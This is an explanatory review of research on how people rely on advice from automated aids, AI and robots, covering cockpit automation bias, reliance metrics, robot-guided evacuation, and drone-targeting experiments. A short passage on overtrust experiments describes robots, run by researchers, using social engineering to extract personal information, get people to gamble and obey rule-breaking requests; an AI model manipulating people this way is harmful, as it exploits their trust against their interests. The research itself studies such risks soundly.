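# How AI advisers and robots change human decisions

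## How people take advice from machines, and how it is measured

AI advice is any machine output that bears on a decision a person still has to make. It can be a recommendation, a risk score, an alarm, a scan with a suspicious spot marked on it, or a few paragraphs of argument from a chat assistant. At least formally, the person makes the final decision and can accept the advice, reject it, or look for more evidence. Organisations often rely on that person to catch the machine's mistakes, so it matters what people do when the machine is wrong.

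Psychologists were studying how people take advice from machines decades before chat assistants existed. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from 1990s research on aircraft automation, and many of its measures come from experiments on how people take advice from one another.

### The cockpit experiments

Airlines and safety agencies automated flight systems largely to reduce human error. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that automation also allowed a new kind of error. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the full set-up and scores.

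Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a screen with four panels. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, pressing a button when a needle entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. In total, 100 events required a response over eight runs of just over eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid, a panel that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, which was true.

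The aid failed twelve times, by design. On six events it stayed silent. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. On another six occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times out of six. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong directives; one student followed none. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an omission error, and acting on wrong machine advice is a commission error. (In her discussion Skitka credits the aided students with 65% accuracy on the silent events, but her own mean of 2.44 misses works out at 59%.)

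Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67, and students without it to 83.68. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without automation outperformed people with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, its users gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group. They gave about two fewer on the events where the aid was silent and about four fewer where it gave a wrong directive, which leaves them five ahead overall.

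That balance depends on how often the aid fails, and the experimenters chose the rate. If the students had gone on behaving in the same way, the aid's advantage would have vanished once it failed on roughly one event in five. (Perhaps they would have become more watchful first. The experiment cannot tell.)

The students underrated the aid, so blind faith is a poor explanation of their errors. They estimated that it was right about 81 or 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its directives. But students who agreed afterwards that the aid had made them more accurate, or had let them off-load responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Because these answers came from 39 people after the fact, they can't show whether the beliefs led to the errors or the errors led to the beliefs.

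Skitka used a written scenario to examine whether the students in the simulator had looked at the gauge and discounted it or had never looked. Seventy students imagined a damaged aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions that each stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. People mostly went with whichever source had the better stated record. Skitka infers that people in the simulator had acted before checking, since these students showed no general preference for the computer when both readings were in front of them. That seems plausible, though a questionnaire differs from the simulator in other ways, above all in leaving people's hands and attention free.

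Most remedies had no reliable effect in a further experiment, in which 144 students worked the simulator alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member to help watch the instruments nor the word "Verify" next to every directive made a difference to either kind of error. An instruction that students must check each directive had no reliable effect. Training that explicitly described omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the normal instructions to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

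### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Skitka and Mosier called their finding automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues apply the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking information. More generally, automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a display reports a fire, even though every other fire indicator is normal.

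Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. A student in the simulator who stops looking at the gauges because the aid has announced one after another will miss the one it doesn't announce. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, which was the situation the joystick created.

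Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors that follow wrong advice to automation bias and errors that follow missing advice to complacency. Skitka counts both kinds of error as automation bias. She argues that a general tendency to slack off cannot be the cause, because the unaided students noticed nearly all of the events that the aided ones missed. The dispute is partly about words, and one lapse of attention could produce either error. It is safer to describe the errors as "omission" and "commission", and to use "complacency" and "automation bias" only for claims about their causes.

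People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates this with a drive to work. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will think little of it. If the satellite navigation made the same mistake, many drivers would be reluctant to use it again in a similar situation.

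Their experiments tested that idea with money at stake. In the first study, students aged about 21 to 24 played admissions officers for a business school and forecast how well real past applicants had done there. Beforehand, one group saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results, another made their own forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to have their bonus depend on their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten applicants. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it forecast better than they did. The same pattern appeared across five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each, and the model forecast better than the participants in all five.

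This seems to conflict with the cockpit results, where people saw an aid err and followed it anyway, but the participants faced different decisions. Dietvorst's decided once, before the task and without time pressure, whether to use the model. Skitka's already had the aid running and had to decide at each event whether checking it was worth the effort, while also tracking a moving target. The same person might well refuse a system when offered the choice, yet follow it without checking once it is switched on.

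### First answer, advice, final answer

To measure how advice changes a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. The usual experiment therefore asks for a answer both before and after the advice. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes the standard design, called the judge-advisor system, which dates to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. One person, the judge, estimates an unknown quantity, sees an adviser's independent estimate, and then gives a final estimate, revised or not.

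Researchers use the same procedure to study advice from machines as advice from people. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants judged whether a review was genuine or deceptive, saw a model's prediction, and judged the same review again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they followed AI advice at the right times. Twenty of these used this stepwise design. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the method has rarely been tested on experts.

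Participants give their first answer before they see the advice because of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number or answer they have already seen. Someone who sees an estimate of 60 will tend to answer closer to 60 than they otherwise would, and researchers can then no longer measure their unaided estimate.

The design also has drawbacks. It tests a more deliberate kind of decision than many real ones. A pilot, for example, does not write down an opinion before a cockpit alarm sounds. Committing to an answer first may make people think harder, or it may anchor them to that answer.

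A machine can also influence people's first answers, the ones they give before seeing its advice on a case. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people classified fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing advice from a screening tool. The researchers noticed that repeated encounters with the tool could shift people's first answers for later patients. Comparing first and final answers would miss that influence.

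### What can happen when person and machine disagree

Take questions with two possible answers. If the person's first answer differs from the AI's, exactly one of them is right, and the person either switches or stays. That gives four outcomes, which von Felten and colleagues take over from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Correct AI reliance: the person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches.
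- Incorrect self-reliance: the person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person stays. This is underreliance.
- Correct self-reliance: the person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person stays.
- Overreliance: the person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches.

When a person's first answer matches the machine's advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on it. The person may have taken the advice as confirmation or ignored it, and the record would look the same. Researchers can therefore measure appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, only when the first answer and the advice differ.

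In an invented example, a person working alone gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and an AI gets 85 right. Both are right in 70 cases, only the person in 10, only the AI in 15, and neither in 5. The person then sees the AI's answer to each case and may revise their own. They keep their answer whenever the two agree. They switch in 12 of the 15 cases where only the AI was right, and in 6 of the 10 where only the person was right.

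| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps the answer | Shows nothing about reliance | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Incorrect self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Shows nothing about reliance | 5 |

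The final score is 70 + 12 + 4 = 86. This is an example of complementarity, in which a person and a machine together decide better than either does alone, although the margin here is only one case. The person also followed the AI in 60% of the cases where only the AI was wrong.

Two ratios measure these facts separately. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the advice was right, here 12/15 = 0.80. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, here 4/10 = 0.40. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on both ratios and get 95 cases right, missing only the five in which both answers were wrong. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and get 85 cases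 right.

The person switched to the AI's answer in 18 of the 25 disagreements, or 72%. If they had picked those 18 at random, their expected score would have been 83.6 rather than 86. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, which added between two and three correct cases out of a hundred. The rest of their gain over 80 came from favouring a source that was right more often than they were. A better AI would raise the total even if the person lost all ability to spot its mistakes, so the total alone is a poor measure of whether anyone is catching errors.

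Simple agreement is an even worse measure. The person's final answer matches the AI's in 93 of the 100 cases, but the advice changed only 18 answers.

The 95 is a demanding standard because it assumes that something in each case reveals who is right. A person who knew only the two answers would do best to side with the AI every time, since it is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, and would score 85. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore sets the benchmark at the best result achievable by combining the information in the person's and the AI's predictions. Researchers have not agreed on which benchmark to use; Raees and Papangelis count three competing views in their 22 studies.

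In this scheme, "overreliance" labels any case where someone abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, whatever the reason. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word suggests people lean on the machine too much, and so favours remedies such as training or a change of procedure, which don't address every cause. Skitka's training experiment fits this warning, since teaching people about both kinds of error reduced only one of them.

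### Weight of advice

A yes-or-no answer can only flip or stay. With a number, people can also move part of the way, and the weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55. They have moved 15 of the 20 points between their estimate and the advice, so the weight on the advice is 15/20 = 0.75. Equivalently, the final estimate is a weighted average of the two numbers, 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

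In experiments with human advisers, the average weight people give advice is commonly 0.2 to 0.3 (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022). *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) also found that people tended to weight their own opinion above the adviser's. A person who gives a machine's estimate a weight of 0.3 is treating it much like advice from another person. To show algorithm aversion, an experiment would have to compare that weight with the weight people give the same advice when it comes from a human.

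Averages also hide how individuals behave. In Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model, people first decline the advice, adopt it fully or compromise. Those who compromise then decide how much weight to give it. If three people out of ten adopt the advice and seven ignore it, the average weight is 0.3, although each person gave it a weight of either 1 or 0.

The formula gives misleading results when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final estimate of 42, the weight is 2, a large value that means almost nothing. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, which is the numerical form of the agreement problem above. The distance between the two may also affect the weight itself, which is the subject of *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*.

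The weight also doesn't show whether moving toward the advice made the person's estimate more accurate. In the first example, going from 40 to 55 gives a weight of 0.75 whatever the true value is. That move cuts the error from 18 to 3 if the true value is 58, but raises it from 2 to 13 if the true value is 42.

### Trust on a questionnaire and reliance in behaviour

Many studies have asked people how far they trust the system instead of measuring how far they rely on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust is an attitude, usually towards a system as a whole, whereas reliance happens case by case and an observer can count it.

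Trust and reliance do not always match. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever having assessed its advice. Even someone who correctly believes that an AI is right in 85% of cases cannot tell from that belief which 15% to overrule. In their literature review, Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

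Skitka's students had a low opinion of the aid's reliability, yet they tended to follow its wrong directives. Professional pilots showed a starker gap between what they said and what they did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had heard a reminder that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have reported that these pilots checked before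 they acted. The trade magazine does not say how many pilots flew, so "virtually all" could be a small number of people.

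## People who follow a robot in an emergency

Someone who opens a door onto a smoke-filled hallway has little to check a machine against except the memory of the way in, whereas the pilots who shut down a healthy engine could have checked the false message against their other instruments. Engineers have proposed robots to guide people out of buildings in emergencies because people evacuate badly. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides on his group's research, Wagner notes that evacuees tend to leave by the door they entered. Crowding at that door can be deadly, and he gives the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. A robot could direct some of the crowd to another exit if people are willing to follow it.

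### The Georgia Tech fire experiment

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard, Alan Wagner and two colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to test people's willingness to follow a robot in an emergency. Their paper is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), and the university's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the procedure.

Volunteers, most of them students, joined a study for $10 without knowing that it would include an emergency. The experimenters asked each of them to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, which a hidden researcher steered. The robot led 13 people to a conference room by an efficient route, but with another 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Each volunteer then closed the conference room door, filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine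 article.

Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the visitor opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke. It was now lit with red LEDs and was pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The visitor could go that way or return to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot. Robinette said in the press release that the researchers had expected the participants whose robot had guided them badly to refuse.

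They then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot. Wagner's slides list three further conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot, and a robot that gave incorrect guidance. For several of these visitors, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed six visitors to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 participants, and subtracting the results for the first 26 gives those for the follow-up runs.

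| What the visitor saw | People | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient guidance, then the fire | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout guidance, then the fire | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up runs: broken robot (5), immobilised robot (5), incorrect guidance (6) | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

According to the paper, most of the six people the robot directed to the dark room, meaning at least four, did not leave the way they had come. But Georgia Tech reports that in follow-up runs, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

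The experiment rules out a large effect of the bad tour, but its groups are small enough that it could easily have missed a modest one, especially since everyone in the comparison group also followed the robot. If one in five people would refuse to follow a robot they had just seen get lost, thirteen people would still all follow it about one time in eighteen.

The first 26 visitors also may not have made a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, and the robot pointed them to a different exit. Such a robot is meant to lead people away from the familiar door. Only the dark room is a clear case of overreliance. Surprisingly, the robot's poor record made no visible difference to the other visitors.

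### Why they followed

Most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot because they thought it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people the wrong way. Wagner concluded similarly in the press release that people credit such machines with more knowledge than the machines have. The pilots' questionnaires are a reason to be careful with explanations like the participants', which people give after they have acted.

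The two main groups differed only in how well the robot had guided them beforehand. Comparing them therefore gives evidence about whether a recent memory of poor performance stops people from following the robot. It can't distinguish between the other explanations, because those applied to everyone.

Authority is one possible explanation. The organisers had introduced the robot and told people to follow it, and it carried an official-looking label. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that it became an authority figure under time pressure. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that several participants who knew of an easy way out said they followed the robot because of its large sign, which lit up during the evacuation. The researchers would have needed to test a robot without a sign, or one that participants came across by chance, to find out how much the label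 or the organisers contributed.

Those same people are evidence against the idea that visitors had no alternative in mind. But according to Wagner's slides, few participants noticed the exit sign, and their attention was on the robot. A brightly lit machine with moving arms may draw more attention than a static sign, regardless of how competent people think the machine is.

The effect of stress is harder to judge, because the smoke experiment had no calm condition for comparison and accounts of how people behave in emergencies differ. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes people in emergencies as tense, easily influenced and likely to react to a robot without considering its performance. But *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research by Kuligowski which found that panic is rare and that evacuees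 mostly form calm, orderly crowds.

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot's guidance. According to Georgia Tech, participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Fear may not be what made the result of the group's physical study different, because that study also used a real robot in the room instead of a picture on a screen, and any of several such differences could matter.

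Another possible explanation is a hypothesis from Wagner's slides on the virtual studies, that people's memory of a bad experience, or their feeling about it, is short-lived. In those studies, the robot gave a roundabout tour of a virtual office, then apologised or promised to do better, either straight after the mistake or when the emergency began. On Wagner's chart, trust was about 23% with the early message and about 70% with the late one. In the physical study, a survey and a magazine article came between the bad tour and the fire.

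Finally, the visitors may not have believed in the fire. They rated the emergency low for realism, although their ratings of confusion changed noticeably. Someone who suspects a staged exercise risks nothing by following the robot, which is probably what the experimenters want to see. Two people stood and waited beside the robot, which is easier to understand if they doubted the danger or were too confused to choose. Disbelief and stress could each explain the same behaviour, and the experiment offers no way to tell them apart.

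Saying that people trusted a robot assumes something about what they were thinking. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach treat the decision to use a system as a stand-in for trust, but concede that it may be habit or mindless behaviour. Their 110 participants imagined a four-week safari holiday with a robot feeding the cat at home. Each day they chose between an exciting trip without a phone and a dull drive to check on the feeding. They checked less often as the successful feedings added up, and in the fourth week the robot failed on three consecutive days. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little lasting effect. This ordinary kind of complacency built up over many successes, so it can't explain what happened at Georgia Tech, where people had known the robot for a few minutes and half of them had only seen it do badly.

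### Crowds, explanations and a simulated gunman

Participants in the Georgia Tech experiment had no crowd to follow instead of the robot. In 2021 Wagner knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own group's research that had tested a physical robot on people, and that robot influenced about 12% of the evacuees. The set-ups differ too much to compare this result directly with Georgia Tech's 26 out of 26, but the gap is a good reason not to quote the Georgia Tech figure as the general rate at which people follow robots.

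His group then used simulations to test whether people would follow a robot or a crowd. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had a robot direct people one way while animated figures moved another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. Wagner's 2021 paper describes another virtual experiment, in which a robot offered to guide people to an exit on the right and some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. Significantly more participants followed a robot that led them all the way than one that handed them over to another robot along the route. Making people more likely to follow a robot helps them only if the robot is right.

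For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people in a physical test of robot-guided evacuations to predict how evacuees move.

Staging a fire is difficult, and ethics boards limit how frightening it can be, so *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality headsets instead. It also acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe the most developed version, a simulated attack by a gunman, in the 2023 workshop paper *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Their design addresses several gaps in the smoke experiment.

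A physical robot first presents the study as an evaluation of possible campus buildings. Participants then put on a headset and tour a virtual building with a virtual copy of the robot. The robot tells them that they can walk anywhere and, later, that they can use any visible exit at any time. They also get two minutes to explore while the robot follows them. These steps are meant to keep participants from assuming that the simulation requires them to obey the robot.

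In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. The participant then hears shots and screams, sees a gunman kill someone, and a window shatters. In the baseline condition, the robot announces an emergency and powers down, so the researchers can see what people do without its advice. In the other two conditions, a humanlike or a less humanlike robot asks the participant to follow it. It recommends hiding even though there are exits nearby, and finally heads for a distant exit close to the gunman, away from the exits other people have just used to escape.

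The baseline is the most useful addition because every visitor at Georgia Tech had a robot pointing the way. The advice is also plainly bad, and the fleeing figures make the alternative obvious. However, the robot makes errors in every condition, so the study does not show how those errors affect trust. Participants also know that no one can shoot them, although the researchers planned to add suits that use electrical stimulation to make injuries hurt. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants took the attack seriously and acted much as people had in earlier physical studies. Their paper does not report how many participants followed the robot, so it is more useful as a guide to running the test than as evidence of the results.

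*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns as reasons to stop giving robots authority in life-threatening emergencies. It proposes a robot that keeps out of the way of people who are leaving instead.

### Robots that influence people without showing the way

A robot that was not acting as a guide would still have some influence. Booth and colleagues placed a wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where a hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. These people did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have been trying to please its organisers. Signs at the doors warned against letting strangers in, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week before.

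Only 3 of 16 people on their own let the plain robot in, but 16 of 21 did when it carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company. This is direct evidence that apparent legitimacy matters, whereas the evidence from the fire experiment was only suggestive. Groups let the plain robot in more often than people on their own did (10 of 14 groups). People identified the robot as a possible bomb threat in 15 encounters, and still helped it in 13 of them.

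People hold doors for other people too. Booth and colleagues mention a 1999 American aviation report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory results may therefore reflect ordinary politeness as much as anything special about robots.

Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues review other experiments of this kind in *Overtrusting robots*. In one, by Salem and colleagues, a robot that behaved erratically asked people to do odd things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. Aroyo and colleagues write that people carried out most of the requests, even those that damaged property or leaked information. But Booth and colleagues write that people in the same experiment were less willing to do things they could not undo, and that none breached digital privacy. In both accounts, people still did some of the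 strange things an unreliable robot asked of them.

The same review also describes a study by Gaudiello and others in which people tended to change their answers to questions to match a robot's suggestions. Aroyo and colleagues consider this borderline overtrust. Going along with a robot can be sensible when the robot has better or more recent information than the person, and it could be useful when a robot tutors a child.

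Two of Aroyo's earlier experiments involved requests that were harder to defend. In one, a robot obtained sensitive personal information from participants and got them to gamble money by using social engineering, which is psychological manipulation that gets people to act in ways that may not be in their interest. In the other, a very humanlike robot in a position of authority got people to obey morally controversial requests that broke rules set beforehand. The review's short summary gives no success rates, so these experiments are evidence that a robot can push people into such choices, but not of how often it would.

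## Drone operators and military analysts who get AI advice on targets

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) recorded people's decisions before and after a robot's advice in two simulations of drone warfare. The visitors in the Georgia Tech fire experiment, by contrast, never said which exit they would have chosen without the robot, so nobody can count how many changed their minds because of it.

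### Two experiments with random advice

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings, one at a time, for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a tick, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen. Participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

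A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and had told participants that the decisions were theirs. It could not actually process images. It agreed with the participant in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. Participants then chose between enemy and civilian again. The robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, and participants decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They did not learn during the task whether they had been right.

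To get participants to take the deaths seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
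| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, almost everyone kept their answer. Over all 12 rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% in the first experiment and from 65% to about 53% in the second.

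In the first experiment, participants' first answers were wrong about 28% of the time, so someone who always gave way would have scored about 28% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Participants scored 53.8% because they gave way more often when they had been wrong. If their first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the others, the averages imply that they switched in about 72% of the cases where the robot was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. So they had some sense of when their memory had failed them, but they still gave up more than half of the right answers that the robot disputed. (The same sum for the second experiment gives 62% and 70%, which is the wrong way round. Holbrook and colleagues report that people there, too, were less likely to give way when they had been right, and the averages alone can't explain the mismatch.)

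Twelve rounds gave participants little basis for concluding that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might reasonably have done so after so much disagreement. A robot that was right 90% of the time would still contradict a person who was right 72% of the time in about a third of the rounds, or four out of twelve, if their errors were independent. The six disagreements participants saw were not conspicuously more than that. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. Someone who believes that, and who barely remembers the picture, has good reason to switch. But the belief rested on little more than the robot's description of itself and a practice round in which the researchers had programmed it to agree.

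People's confidence also changed with the robot's opinion. Those who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. This could matter as much as the reversals, because a person who feels surer has less reason to look for more evidence before firing.

Participants were more reluctant to change their judgment from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot's bad advice was more likely to make them call off an attack than start one. In the simulation both errors cost innocent lives, so this reluctance did not make people more accurate, but it suggests that they took the task seriously.

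### The robot's body and voice

In the first experiment, 66 participants sat across from a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, and 69 saw the same robot projected on a screen at the same height. The robot's physical presence had no detectable effect on how often participants reversed their decisions.

The second experiment varied how human the robot seemed. Participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a plain machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% when that machine used only a text box. The talking machine had no face or limbs but was at least as persuasive as the humanoid, so the slightly lower rate with text is probably due to the lack of conversation. Removing a robot's face may not prevent overreliance, since participants changed their answers in most disagreements even with the text box.

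People who rated the robot as more intelligent yielded to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues infer that participants trusted its competence rather than simply deferring to it as an authority. But participants gave these ratings after the task, when those who had taken the robot's advice on whom to kill had a motive to think well of it.

### What people without military training can show

Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for identifying threats, and they call for tests on soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Participants had only a fading memory to rely on and no way to check it, while a real analyst may have other sensors, colleagues and some knowledge of the system's past performance. The experiments show how people behave when they are unsure and can't check, so the 58% and 67% figures are not estimates for a drone crew.

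Training could raise or lower those figures. It can teach operators where a system tends to fail, or to act quickly on whatever the system reports. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so people might have deferred to a confident colleague just as often.

Some evidence comes from military personnel. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, studied aviators in a simulator in 2026 and found that their stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how they used it.

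### A little experience of AI, and a lot

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) compared advice from machines with advice from people. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

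Respondents practised five times with feedback and got 2.65 right on average, little better than guessing. They then did ten harder rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer and the aircraft partly or wholly obscured. After their first answer, they usually saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

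They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed, so it can't be compared directly with Holbrook's much higher figures. With those rounds included, Holbrook's participants changed about 30% of their answers in the first experiment and 35% in the second. Respondents showed no general preference for machines. Human advisers changed more minds than AI advisers when the adviser was well tested, but fewer when the adviser was still in testing.

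Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how these choices varied with people's background in AI. They scored each respondent on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it, and experience of using it or of programming. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat higher scores, and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

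Their explanation draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People with no background in AI distrust it, a tendency called algorithm aversion. People with a slight background have seen enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits, so they rely on it too much. Those with the most background know its uses and its faults, so their reliance on it is more balanced.

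The better evidence that people with more background in AI use its advice in a more balanced way is which answers they changed. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that went from wrong to right, rather than right to wrong, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Switching rates alone don't establish more balanced use, because a switch could correct a mistake or introduce one, and the people with the most background switched even less often than those the theory calls averse.

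The people being compared still differ in many other ways, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and several other characteristics. The top end of the curve is the least certain because few respondents scored near it. Only 25 of the 9,016 got full marks on both knowledge questions.

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel use decision aids to identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to assume they would do it differently from the public. This is the weakest part of their case, because armed forces train junior personnel too, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned particular habits.

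### Missed threats and false alarms

The errors in the advice followed no pattern in the Holbrook and Horowitz experiments, but a real warning system often makes one kind of error more than another. If its designers set it to react to faint signs of danger, it will give more false alarms but miss fewer threats than if they set it to wait for strong signs.

Researchers in this area use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean doing nothing when the system stays silent, a narrower sense of "reliance" than elsewhere in the field. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) gives the example of a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it goes off are complying, and people who stay inside while it is quiet are relying on it.

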